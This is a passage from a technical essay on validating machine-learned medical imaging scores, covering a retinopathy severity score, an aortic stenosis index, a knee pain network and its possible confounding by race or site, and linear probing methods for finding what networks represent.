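The Cumulative Disease Score changes the construct by design, because it adds up severity along the colon and so reflects extent as well as depth. This improves the measurement if total inflammation matters more to patients than the worst ulcer. The ARGES distal colon score was trained on a target much closer to the Mayo subscore, so its gain more likely comes from lower error and finer steps than from a change of construct. A good check would be to test whether changes in the score follow changes in calprotectin or biopsies among patients whose Mayo subscore stayed the same. A breakdown by initial severity or extent of disease would also help to separate the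 explanations, but the ANTHEM-UC presentation did not include one.

### The infant retina

The vascular severity score for retinopathy of prematurity runs from 1 to 9 and comes from a network designed to assess plus disease. *Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* compared it with the judgements of 34 experts from the committee that maintains the disease's international classification. On 30 photographs, the score had a correlation of 0.90 with the experts' average, and the average correlation between pairs of experts was 0.88.

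These figures do not show that the network outperformed an expert. Each expert should correlate at about √0.88, or 0.94, with the average of a large panel, by the same square-root rule as for the reliability ceiling. The network's 0.90 is slightly lower, although with only 30 photographs its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.95. This correlation also still measures agreement with clinicians. The score was also associated with the stage of the disease, which doctors assessed by examining the eye directly. Stage describes the edge of the growing blood vessels, not the width and twisting of those at the back of the eye, so this evidence is more independent.

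Taylor, Brown and colleagues tracked the score across 5,255 examinations of 871 infants between 2011 and 2016 in *Monitoring Disease Progression with a Quantitative Severity Scale for Retinopathy of Prematurity*. The median score was 1.1 in eyes without the disease and 7.5 in eyes that needed treatment. They also compared eyes that eventually needed treatment with eyes that did not.

| Age | Difference in median score |
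|---|---|
| 30 to 32 weeks | 0.06 |
| 32 to 34 weeks | 0.75 |
| 34 to 36 weeks | 3.56 |
| 36 to 38 weeks | 3.71 |
| 38 to 40 weeks | 3.24 |

The large differences from 34 weeks onward are weak evidence of prediction, because some of these eyes probably already needed treatment. The decision to treat also depends heavily on plus disease, which the network learned to recognise. The difference of 0.75 at 32 to 34 weeks is more interesting, since it may precede the decision to treat. To show that the score gives earlier warning than a doctor, researchers would have to test whether it adds information to the doctor's grade at that age.

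Gupta, Campbell and colleagues, in *A quantitative severity scale for retinopathy of prematurity*, tracked the score before, during and after treatment. The score fell as the disease improved clinically in 46 eyes treated with a laser or the drug bevacizumab. Unlike the colitis trials, this study had no untreated comparison group, and withholding treatment from such infants would be unethical. Doctors treat when the disease looks worst, so the score would probably fall somewhat even if treatment didn't help. The study shows that the score can go down as well as up, but not how much of the fall was due to treatment.

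### The aortic valve

In aortic stenosis, the valve through which blood leaves the heart narrows, so blood passes through it faster. Cardiologists measure the peak speed by Doppler ultrasound, and 4 metres per second or more usually means severe disease. The Digital Aortic Stenosis Severity index (DASSi) is the output, from 0 to 1, of a neural network trained to recognise severe stenosis in ultrasound videos without Doppler.

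Oikonomou, Holste and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodality Video-Based AI Biomarker For Aortic Stenosis Development And Progression*, tested the index in 8,798 Yale patients without severe stenosis. Its correlation was 0.63 with the peak speed of blood through the valve and −0.53 with the area of the valve opening. Doppler measurements help define the severe cases in the training data, so they are not entirely independent evidence. But the network was trained only to separate severe stenosis from everything else, so its training labels did not show it how to rank milder cases.

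The study also contains discriminant evidence. The index was almost uncorrelated with ejection fraction (−0.01), the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and with the volume pumped per beat (−0.02), so it does not simply reflect a weak heart. However, age and sex explained 19 per cent of its variation, and it was associated with high blood pressure, obesity and diabetes. Oikonomou and colleagues acknowledge that the index may partly detect a form of heart disease that is not specific to the valve.

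Over a median of about four years, 715 of the Yale patients had their valve replaced. After adjustment for peak speed, ejection fraction, age, sex and ethnicity, each increase of 0.1 in the index multiplied the risk of replacement by 1.21. But the index barely improved prediction for individual patients. The C-statistic, the probability that a model correctly ranks two patients by risk, rose from 0.896 to 0.902. In a second hospital with only 56 replacements, the corresponding risk ratio was 1.08, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.26.

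The researchers did only half of the two-way test, because they added the index to a model that already contained peak speed but did not test whether peak speed adds anything to a model that contains the index. Peak speed has an advantage as a predictor of valve replacement, because doctors use it to decide who needs the operation. But a single Doppler reading contains random error, so some of the index's contribution may come from being a second, independent measurement of the same narrowing.

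That error creates a more serious problem for another of the study's results. After the same adjustments, each 0.1 increase in the index was associated with peak speed rising an extra 0.033 metres per second per year. Suppose no valve narrows, so the two measurements are V₁ = T + e₁ and V₂ = T + e₂, where T is the true speed and e₁ and e₂ are measurement errors. The apparent change is then e₂ − e₁. Among patients with the same V₁, those with a high index tend to have a higher T and therefore a lower e₁, so their measured speed will tend to rise at the next visit even though their valves have not changed. This artefact need not explain the whole association. Researchers could remove it by adjusting for the first measurement and calculating progression only from the second onward.

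The researchers also applied the network to magnetic resonance videos of the heart from 45,474 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, after converting the videos into a form it could process. The median index was 0.32 in people with diagnosed stenosis and 0.19 in the rest, a difference that an artefact of ultrasound machines could not cause. People with an index of 0.2 or more had 11.4 times the adjusted risk of valve replacement, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only 52 operations (confidence interval 2.56 to 50.6).

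Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a similar index from South Korea in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced comprehensive assessment of the aortic valve stenosis continuum in echocardiography*. They trained a network simultaneously on stages of stenosis, peak speed, pressure difference and valve area. The index rises as the last three measurements worsen, but because the network learned from them, this shows only that the training worked. The South Korean government funded the study, and some of the authors work for Ontact Health, which develops the software.

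Each 10-point increase on the index's 100-point scale multiplied the risk of cardiovascular death, hospital admission for heart failure or valve replacement by 2.19, 1.64 and 1.61 in three groups of patients. Park's group adjusted these ratios for age, sex, body mass index, high blood pressure and diabetes, but not for the Doppler measurements. The index therefore adds predictive information beyond a patient's general health. But a network that only reproduced the Doppler measurements could achieve the same ratios, so they come from an easier test than DASSi's 1.21, although they are larger.

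## Analysing the cases where model and clinician disagree

When a network and a radiologist give the same knee different scores, the radiologist may have misread the film, the scale may leave out a visible sign of damage, or the network may have used a shortcut. Averages over the test set cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers examine the images on which the scores differ and look for what they have in common.

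### Finding the cases and reading them again

A discordant case is an image on which the learned score and the reference reading differ by more than reading error explains. Let σ_e be the standard deviation of a reader's random error, and let σ_f be the standard deviation of the model's output when technicians repeat the film or researchers retrain the model. If the two scores otherwise agreed on every image, their difference would have a standard deviation of √(σ_e² + σ_f²). With σ_e = 0.5 grades and σ_f = 0.2 grades, that standard deviation is 0.54 grades, and about 5 per cent of images would differ by more than 1.06 grades from error alone. A researcher who finds 90 such differences among 1,000 knees should expect error to account for about 50 of them.

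New clinicians then grade the images on which the model and the original clinician disagreed. They should see neither score, because a reader who knows that the model gave an image a 3 may look harder for damage. They also should not know which images had conflicting scores, so the researcher mixes in others on which the scores agreed.

The new grades will tend to move towards the model even if the model is at fault. Choosing the largest differences also chooses readings with unusually large errors, which a new reader won't repeat. As in the calculation of the reliability ceiling, let the original reading be M + e, with M the readers' average grade, and let the model's output be M + u. If e and u are independent and normally distributed, a new reading closes on average this share of the gap:

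σ_e² / (σ_e² + σ_u²)

With σ_e = 0.5 and σ_u = 0.25, the share is 80 per cent. A developer could truthfully report that new experts mostly agreed with the network, even though u in this example is entirely model error. A better approach is to average several new readings of each image and study how the network's score differs from that average, since this difference estimates u.

After grading, the readers should also describe anything unusual on the film, whether or not it is part of the scale. Software can suggest where to look. *RadDiff* (2026) describes a system that compares two sets of radiology images and lists the differences in words. Its developers applied it to chest radiographs from patients whom a classifier had labelled White or Asian with more than 95 per cent confidence. One listed difference was that ports for long-term infusions were more common in the White group, and the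 developers concluded that non-biological confounders largely drove the classifier's predictions. The system could also compare discordant knees with knees of the same grade on which the scores agreed, but radiologists would still have to check that the listed differences are real.

### What is left of the score after the grade

Discordant cases are the extremes of a difference that exists on most images. To use all the images, a researcher regresses the learned score f on the clinical score S and on the features that make up the scale, such as spur size and joint space narrowing:

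f = α + βS + γ₁Z₁ + … + γ_kZ_k + r

The remainder r is the part of the learned score that the grade and its features do not account for. If r is related to cartilage thickness on magnetic resonance images, the network has probably detected damage that the grade misses. If r differs between scanners or hospitals among similar patients, the network is more likely to have learned a shortcut. If r predicts later pain or surgery, the information it carries may or may not concern the joint.

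Random error in the grade complicates this analysis, as it does tests of whether a learned score improves the prediction of an outcome. If a network has learned M exactly and nothing else, regressing its output on a single reading with reliability ρ still leaves 1 − ρ of the output's variance unexplained, or 36 per cent if ρ is 0.64. This remainder would correlate with cartilage loss even though the network had detected nothing that readers on average miss. Averaging several readings again reduces the problem. Treating each grade as a separate category also helps, because if the learned score follows the grade along a curve, fitting a straight line leaves a remainder that varies with severity.

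### Comparing groups of patients at the same grade

Suppose that women with grade 2 knees receive higher learned scores than men with grade 2 knees. The network may overrate women's knees, or radiologists may underrate them. Write the grade as S = T + b_G + e and the learned score as f = T + c_G, where T is the true severity and b_G and c_G are the amounts by which the readers and the model overrate group G. If severity has the same spread in both groups and everything is normally distributed, the gap in average learned score between groups 1 and 0 at the same grade is

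gap = (c₁ − c₀) − ρ(b₁ − b₀) + (1 − ρ)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ is a group's average severity and ρ is the reliability of the grade within a group. The last term arises even without any bias, because a grade 2 is more likely to be an underestimate in a group with more severe disease.

If the gap is 0.4 grades, ρ is 0.8 and average severity differs by 0.5 grades, reading error accounts for 0.1 grades of the gap. The other 0.3 could mean that the model overrates group 1 by 0.3, that the readers underrate it by 0.375, or some mixture of the two. More images with the same two scores would not show which explanation is correct.

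Comparing the groups' grades at equal learned score, as well as their learned scores at equal grade, can help separate bias from reading error. If error alone caused the gap, the sicker group would have higher learned scores at equal grade. It would also have higher grades at equal learned score, provided the learned score contains some error too. Bias in either score tends to make a group higher in one comparison and lower in the other. To find out which score is biased, the researcher needs another measure of severity whose errors do not depend on the group.

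The bias can lie in the learned score even when the model does what its developers trained it to do. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that US hospitals used to allocate scarce healthcare resources. The algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally needy White patients because it used predicted cost of care as a measure of need. Anyone who took those scores as the truth would have concluded that Black patients' needs were being overstated.

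The RSNA Daily Bulletin reports a study led by Bardia Khosravi at the Mayo Clinic in which networks diagnosed knee osteoarthritis accurately but showed bias by sex and, to a lesser extent, by race. If such a study uses the radiologist's grade as its standard, a difference in accuracy between groups is ambiguous in the same way as a gap between groups at equal grade.

### A knee score trained on pain

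Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, argued that the clinical grade was at fault. They trained their network to predict patients' reported pain rather than the radiologists' grade, so a disagreement between the network and the grade does not in itself mean that either is wrong.

Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation, or from knee damage that the grade does not capture. Surgery can help only if the cause is knee damage.

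The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The dataset had one observation for each knee at each visit, for a total of 36,369 observations from 4,172 people. The network received an X-ray of both knees and predicted the pain score for one of them, on a questionnaire scale from 0 to 100. It also learned to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade and 18 other features of the X-ray, which the researchers hoped would steer it towards medically meaningful features. They tested the predicted pain score, ALG-P, on 11,320 observations from 1,295 people whose X-rays they had kept out of training.

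ALG-P explained 16 per cent of the variance in pain (interval 13 to 19), compared with 10 per cent for the grade (8 to 13). The two measures differed much more on the gaps in pain between groups, which the table gives in points on the pain scale.

| Groups compared | No adjustment | At equal grade | At equal ALG-P | Share accounted for: grade, ALG-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and non-Black | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9%, 43% |
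| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16%, 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8%, 30% |

Pierson's group concluded that much of the unexplained pain stems from features within the knee that standard grades miss. They also simulated a rule under which patients with both severe pain and severe damage would be considered for knee replacement. Measuring damage by ALG-P instead of the grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11 to 22 per cent. They call this analysis speculative. If ALG-P partly measures pain from other causes, some of the additional patients would have an operation that could not relieve that pain.

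### More than a finer version of the grade

To test whether ALG-P predicted pain better than the five grades simply because a continuous score has finer steps, Pierson's group divided it into five categories of the same sizes as the grades. R² fell only from 0.16 to 0.15, and the categories still accounted for 4.5 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 4.7 times for the continuous score. The categories matched the radiologists' grade on 49 per cent of knees, so ALG-P put the knees in a substantially different order.

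The grade alone explained 57 per cent of ALG-P's variance, and the grade and 18 standard features together explained 73 per cent. Reading error probably does not account for all the variance that the grade left unexplained. When the researchers trained a similar network to predict the grade, it explained 87 per cent of the grade's variance, which leaves at most 13 per cent for random error. (Judging by the mean squared error of 0.35 in the same test, the network explained closer to 80 per cent.) If ALG-P had learned only the readers' average grade, the grade would therefore have left at most about a fifth of its variance unexplained, rather than 43 per cent.

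However, the 73 per cent figure may understate how much of ALG-P comes from familiar features. Apart from joint space narrowing, readers had graded the additional features only in people who developed osteoarthritis in at least one knee during the study, and Pierson's group entered zero for everyone else. A small spur in one of their knees would have been visible to the network but recorded as zero in the regression, so its effect would have ended up in the remainder.

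The remainder predicted pain. When the researchers added the standard features to a regression of pain on ALG-P, the coefficient of ALG-P rose only from 0.94 to 0.95. When they included both ALG-P and the grade, the grade no longer had a detectable association with pain (P = 0.20). ALG-P is therefore not just a reweighting of spurs and narrowing, at least as the readers recorded them. But a shortcut would also predict pain independently of those features, so the result does not establish that the additional information concerns knee damage.

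The comparison with magnetic resonance imaging is harder to reconcile with the idea that ALG-P detects damage radiologists miss. Scans existed for 22 per cent of the observations, and readers had scored them for cartilage loss, damage to the meniscus (the cartilage pad in the joint) and lesions in the bone marrow. In this subset, ALG-P accounted for 52 per cent of the racial gap in pain and the scan findings for only 2 per cent. Pierson's group presents this as evidence that the result does not depend on using the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. But if the plain film shows painful damage that radiologists overlook, a scan that shows soft tissue directly should reveal at least some of it. The analysis reduced the scan findings to ten yes-or-no variables, which may have lost the relevant detail. A more direct test would relate the remainder of ALG-P to the full scan readings, but Pierson's group does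 not report one.

ALG-P also predicted later pain: with current pain held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in ALG-P multiplied the odds of severe pain at later visits by 1.5. A feature that revealed a patient's income could also predict later pain, because the causes of pain outside the knee often persist too. ALG-P predicted a worsening grade as well, but only by 0.07 standard deviations, and error in the first grade could produce such an association without real progression, as with the aortic valve measurements.

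### Beer and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024, *Scientific Reports*) showed that a network can easily find predictive information unrelated to the joint in the same cohort's films. They trained ResNet-18 networks, the same architecture as Pierson's, to predict from a knee radiograph whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. The networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. They used over 25,000 films, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

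These results are closer to Pierson's when both are expressed as R². If half the patients avoided beer and the network's scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.73 would correspond to an R² of about 0.16, the same as for ALG-P and pain. On the same assumptions, the AUC of 0.63 for beans would correspond to about 0.05, close to the 0.06 by which ALG-P improved on the grade. Uneven groups would lower both figures. Irrelevant features in these films can therefore produce an improvement of this size.

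Hill's group traced the predictions to confounders, variables associated with both the film and the patient's diet. The study's clinical centres used different equipment, and people's habits vary from place to place. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), Koback, Hill and colleagues used the same cohort to train a network that identified the clinical centre from the film with over 95 per cent accuracy. They also found that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed considerably between centres, so recognising the centre could help a network predict outcomes.

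The researchers then tried to remove the confounders. Health Imaging reports that when they took away differences in manufacturer or site, the networks still found other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* describes these attempts as only marginally successful. The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. Testing for one known confounder is therefore weak evidence that the others are absent.

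Some of the relevant features may also be anatomical. In *Knee Imaging Biomarkers for Sex and Race*, Yi, Xin and colleagues (2023) predicted sex with an AUC of 0.99 on this cohort's radiographs and 0.91 on 150 films from elsewhere. If men and women differ in how often they avoid beer, a network could use the shape of the bones to predict beer avoidance. It would not need cues from markers or the scanner, and cropping the film to the joint would not prevent it from making the prediction.

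Hill's experiment trained networks to predict something the knee contains no direct information about, so they could reduce their training error only through indirect associations. Pain is different because knee damage can cause it directly. Hill's group acknowledged that even if a network can learn a confounder, a network trained for another task may not use it. Their result is a reason to test Pierson's score rigorously, but it does not show that the score relies on confounders.

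### Which checks answer the worry

Pierson's strongest safeguard against differences between centres was to train the network on four of the five recruitment sites and test it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, R² was 0.13 for the network and 0.10 for the grade, and the network accounted for 31 per cent of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7 per cent for the grade. All the patients in each test came from a single site, so a feature that only identifies the site could not have distinguished them. The network still accounted for 4.4 times as much of the gap as the grade, compared with 4.7 times when no site was held out, so site markings cannot explain most of the result.

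Differences within a site could still matter, for instance if one clinic replaced its X-ray machine halfway through the study. Pierson's group therefore added the site and the visit to the regression of pain on ALG-P, along with age, sex, marital status, current and maximum body mass index, past knee injury or surgery, smoking and drinking. The coefficient of ALG-P fell from 0.94 to 0.77 but remained clearly above zero. ALG-P also predicted pain better than the grade did within each of four bands of body mass index.

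These checks show that weight and the other listed variables do not fully account for ALG-P's ability to predict pain. Together, these variables still explained 32 per cent of the variance in ALG-P, although not all of this is contamination, because age and weight also contribute to the disease.

Race is the more difficult case. Let the patient's pain be P = K + L, where K comes from the knee and L from everything else. A network that minimises squared error approaches

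f*(X) = E[K|X] + E[L|X]

If the patient's race can be predicted from the film, and race is associated with L, the second term differs between the groups. If race could be predicted perfectly, the ideal network's average prediction for each group would equal that group's average pain. The score would then account for the entire racial gap in pain, even if none of that gap came from the knee.

Networks appear able to detect race from this cohort's films. Yi's group trained one that distinguished white from non-white patients with an AUC of 0.98. That figure may be too high, because they had about two images per participant and describe splitting the images, not the patients, between training and testing, so one of a patient's knees could have been used for training and the other for testing. On the 150 outside films, the AUC was 0.79, still well above chance. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues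 (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks could also detect race from several other kinds of image, and that body mass index did not explain this ability.

Pierson's group argued that ALG-P had not simply learned to recognise race or social status, because it still predicted pain when they added race, income and education to the regression, although its coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.83. ALG-P also predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and among non-Black patients. These findings show that ALG-P's predictions reflect more than race, but they don't show how much of the 43 per cent is due to race.

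The amount of the gap that a score accounts for equals its coefficient within groups times the difference between the groups' average scores. Suppose the coefficient is 0.9 and the averages differ by 5 points. The score then accounts for 4.5 points of the published 10.6-point gap, or 42 per cent. Now suppose that only 2 of the 5 points reflect knee damage, and that the network adds the other 3 whenever a film has features typical of Black patients. This addition is the same for everyone in the group, so it changes neither how well the score predicts within groups nor its coefficient once race is in the regression. ALG-P would pass both of Pierson's checks, but knee damage would account for only 1.8 points, or 17 per cent of the gap.

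ALG-P accounted for less than half of the gap. A network that made full use of race would have accounted for nearly all of it, so this result favours Pierson.

The experiment on training-set diversity gives a better idea of the lower limit. Pierson's group removed all Black patients from the training data and compared the resulting network with five others, trained on sets of the same size from which non-Black patients had been removed at random. The network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or about 21 per cent of the gap, while the other five averaged 4.9 times as much, or about 44 per cent. The group concluded that diverse data had helped the network to learn signs of painful disease that are more common in Black patients.

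The network may equally well have learned to associate features typical of Black patients with more pain, which it could do only if its training data included Black patients. The increase from 21 to 44 per cent could therefore come from recognising disease, race, or both. The 21 per cent is easier to defend as recognition of disease, because 97 per cent of the non-Black patients in the study were white, so the network had little opportunity to link race with pain. It could still have learned to associate pain with other features that differ between Black and white patients, such as body weight.

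Removing a group from the training data does not remove information about race from a network's features. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, researchers adapted networks trained to predict breast density so that they predicted race instead. The networks predicted race about equally well whether or not their original training images had varied by race. This information would distort a density score only if the network's output depended on it.

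Comparing the two knees of the same person would reduce the influence of race, because both knees share the patient's race, income, weight and clinic. A network trained to predict which knee hurts more, and by how much, would gain nothing from detecting these characteristics. If its score for single knees still accounted for around 40 per cent of the racial gap, Pierson's interpretation would be much more convincing. Researchers could also run each check on the beans network. If that network passed a check, passing the same check would be only weak evidence that a pain score is valid.

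Pierson and colleagues say they could not determine which features of the knee their network uses. Their heat map highlighted the joint, which is the right region, but *Mask of Truth*, a study of networks for chest radiographs and retinal photographs, warns that a network may focus on the correct region without using the correct feature. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the heat maps from Hill's networks as spurious and repeats the call for "extraordinary scrutiny" of associations found in this way.

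A blinded re-reading of the knees with a low grade and a high ALG-P would have helped to identify the features, but Pierson's group did not do one. If new radiologists found more spurs than the first readers had recorded, the original grades would be wrong. If they agreed with the original grades but noticed something else that the painful knees had in common, the scale would be incomplete.

### Later evidence from another hospital

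Pierson and colleagues asked for their findings to be tested in independent populations. The *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024) provides suitable data, linking X-rays from a large US health system to pain scores, race and later surgery.

The closest follow-up so far uses these data but does not test ALG-P. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, sorted 20,030 patients into three groups by age, Kellgren-Lawrence grade, pain and other illnesses, but not race. One group had an average pain score of 8.1 out of 10 and moderate damage (average grade 2.5). Another had more severe damage (average grade 2.9) but an average pain score of 4.0. The third group was younger, with mild damage and frequent past injuries.

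Black patients made up 54 per cent of the high-pain group, compared with 29 and 31 per cent of the other two groups. About half of all Black patients were in the high-pain group, compared with about a quarter of White patients. Patients in the high-pain group were also less likely to have a knee replaced later than those with more severe damage, after adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race.

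This supports Pierson's starting point, that pain out of proportion to the grade is more common among Black patients. The finding about surgery fits the concern that doctors rely heavily on the grade. Neither result shows whether the additional pain comes from the knee. Also, a neural network, rather than radiologists, graded the films in the Emory data. If the network underrates the damage in Black patients' knees, some of the apparent mismatch between pain and damage would come from the network's errors. To rule this out, radiologists would need to grade a sample of films from both groups without seeing the network's grades.

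## Probing the network for what it represents

Pierson's group could not determine which features of the knee their network used to predict pain. One way to investigate is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts a known variable, such as joint space width, from the network's internal activations. If the probe predicts the variable accurately in new patients, the activations contain information about it. Researchers need further tests to determine whether the network's score depends on that information.

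### How a linear probe works

Most of an image network's layers serve to turn the image into a list of numbers, the activations h. The last layer computes the score from them:

f = v·h + d

Here v·h means multiplying each activation by its weight in the list v and adding the products. DenseNet-121, a common network design, has 1,024 activations at this point.

To build a probe for joint space width, the researcher chooses a layer, usually the one just before the score, and passes several thousand films through the network while keeping its weights fixed. This gives a list h for each film. The researcher then finds the weights w and the constant c for which

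width ≈ w·h + c

has the smallest squared error, usually with a penalty on large weights. For a category such as the make of scanner, logistic regression does the same job.

The last step is to test the probe on new patients, which means all films of one patient must stay on the same side of the split. Without the penalty, a probe with 1,024 weights could match the widths of 1,000 training knees exactly even if the activations were random numbers, so its accuracy on the training films is little evidence that the network represents width.

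The choice of layer affects what a result means. Early layers keep details of the image that later layers discard, so a probe may identify the scanner from an early layer even if no information about the scanner remains when the network computes the score. If no linear probe can predict the scanner from the last layer, and the probe had enough data, then the score cannot be correlated with the scanner. This is because the score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so the best linear probe must predict any variable at least as well as the score does.

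For a knee score, the obvious variables to probe first are the features that define the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, such as spurs and joint space width. If a probe cannot recover spur size, the network probably arrives at its grades some other way. Probes for related anatomy, such as leg alignment or cartilage thickness measured on MRI, can reveal whether the network has learned signs of disease that the scale omits. Researchers should also probe for things the score ought to ignore, including the scanner, the hospital and the year of the X-ray. Age and body weight are harder to classify because they contribute to the disease and can also act as shortcuts.

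Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, probed a network they had trained to predict Kellgren-Lawrence grades in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the cohort Pierson's group used. Their probes predicted ten features radiologists had graded, including narrowing, spurs and calcification. The best probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' readings.

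### Controls

The probe itself may do some of the work. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes how the method spread among researchers who study language models, and most of the controls come from that field. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the measure that follows from this:

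selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that identified parts of speech with similar accuracy, which is a reason to keep probes simple.

For knee films, the researcher can give each patient a random label and use it for all of that patient's films. If the training and test patients are different people, no probe should predict these labels better than chance. A better result would mean that some patients' films are in both sets.

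An untrained network is another baseline. Even with random weights, a network preserves much of the information in an image, such as its brightness and the outline of the body. If a probe predicts sex almost as well from a network with random weights as from the trained network, training contributed little to the probe's accuracy.

The third control is for variables that correlate with severity. If the activations contain only severity, and severity has a correlation of 0.5 with age, a probe will still explain 25 per cent of the variance in age. The researcher should therefore fit the probe among knees of the same grade, or test whether grade and activations together predict age better than grade alone. The 0.72 that Koh's group found needs the same adjustment, because spurs and narrowing define the grade, and a probe could recover a good part of them from a network that represented only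 the grade.

All of this assumes that retraining the network gives nearly the same score, because otherwise the results describe only one training run.

### Race and sex in chest radiographs

The best-studied probes in medical imaging look for race and sex in networks that read chest radiographs. The radiographs do contain information about race. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks directly to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest radiographs. For identifying Black patients, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from a different one.

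They then tried to explain how the networks predicted race, but could not. Diagnoses alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build did so with an AUC of 0.65. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. They did better than chance even on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, so cropping or blurring is not a practical way to remove the information.

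Results may differ for other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos recorded at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that vary between racial groups.

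Gichoya's group also found that they could predict race from the activations of networks trained to detect disease. They concluded that such models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes" for different groups. This conclusion goes further than their experiments, which tested whether networks could predict race, not whether a diagnosis depended on race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues examined this inference in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), using the same two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect 14 conditions, froze them and fitted a new last layer to predict race or sex. They did the same with a network trained only on everyday photographs and one with random weights. The table gives the AUC for separating each racial group from the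 other two in CheXpert.

| Network before probing | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe could predict race as well from the network trained on photographs, which had never processed a radiograph, as from the disease networks. The probe's success therefore does not show that the disease networks learned anything about race from their training, because general-purpose features such as edges and textures are enough to predict it. The results for sex were similar, with AUCs above 0.90 for all the trained networks.

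Glocker's group also trained a network on disease, race and sex together. This network predicted race with an average AUC about 0.17 higher than the probes did, but detected disease no better. A linear probe on a network trained only on disease therefore misses much of the available information about race.

They then looked for signs that the diagnosis depended on race. They resampled the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, and plotted the directions in which the activations varied most. Race showed no obvious pattern along the direction that separated healthy from diseased patients. But the network's output for pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, was distributed differently for Black patients than for White or Asian patients. The network detected 72 per cent of effusions in Black patients, compared with 78 per cent in White and 80 per cent in Asian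 patients.

Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they say they could have missed a weak effect. Their plots are an indirect test because a direction with little variation can still have a large weight in the diagnosis. Even if the network did not use race, the lower detection rate could come from errors in the labels or from smaller effusions that are harder to see.

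### Why a network may represent age without using it

The difference between representing a variable and using it follows from the formula for the score. Let w be a direction in the space of activations, scaled to length 1. Moving h a distance k along w changes the score by

v·(h + kw) − v·h = k(v·w)

If the two directions are perpendicular, v·w is zero and the score does not change.

For example, a network might have only two activations, h₁ for severity in grades and h₂ for the patient's age in decades above 60. The score is h₁, so v = (1, 0). A probe with w = (0, 1) reads the age perfectly. A 65-year-old with a grade 2 knee has h = (2, 0.5) and a score of 2. Moving h two decades along the age direction changes it to (2, 2.5) but leaves the score at 2.

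The score can nevertheless correlate with age across patients. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance between the score and the probe's output is vᵀΣw. In the example, this is the covariance between h₁ and h₂. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5 because older patients tend to have worse knees, the score also has a correlation of 0.5 with age, as any accurate measure of severity would.

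The opposite mistake is also possible, because a score can depend on age even if v and w are perpendicular. Suppose severity T (in grades) and age A (in decades) are unrelated, and the activations are h₁ = T + A and h₂ = T. The probe computes age as h₁ − h₂, so its direction is (1, −1)/√2. A score of (h₁ + h₂)/2 has weights (½, ½), which are perpendicular to that direction. But the score equals T + A/2, so each additional decade of age raises it by half a grade.

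The probe's weights specify how to read age from the activations, but the activations may change in a different direction as patients get older. One more decade of age changes h by b = (1, 0), and v·b = ½ is the correct effect on the score. To estimate b, the researcher reverses the probe's regression and predicts each activation from age.

### Removing a variable from the activations

A direct way to test whether a network uses a variable is to remove it from the activations and see how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), and found that a probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with the property's importance for the model's task.

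The simplest method deletes the part of h that lies along the probe's direction: h′ = h − (w·h)w. But *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that probes also pick up features that merely correlate with the property, so the deletion can damage those as well. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that makes the smallest change to the activations that leaves them uncorrelated with the variable. When the researcher knows each patient's age, it is

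h′ = h − b(A − Ā), where b = Cov(h, A)/Var(A)

and Ā is the average age. Afterwards, no linear probe can recover age.

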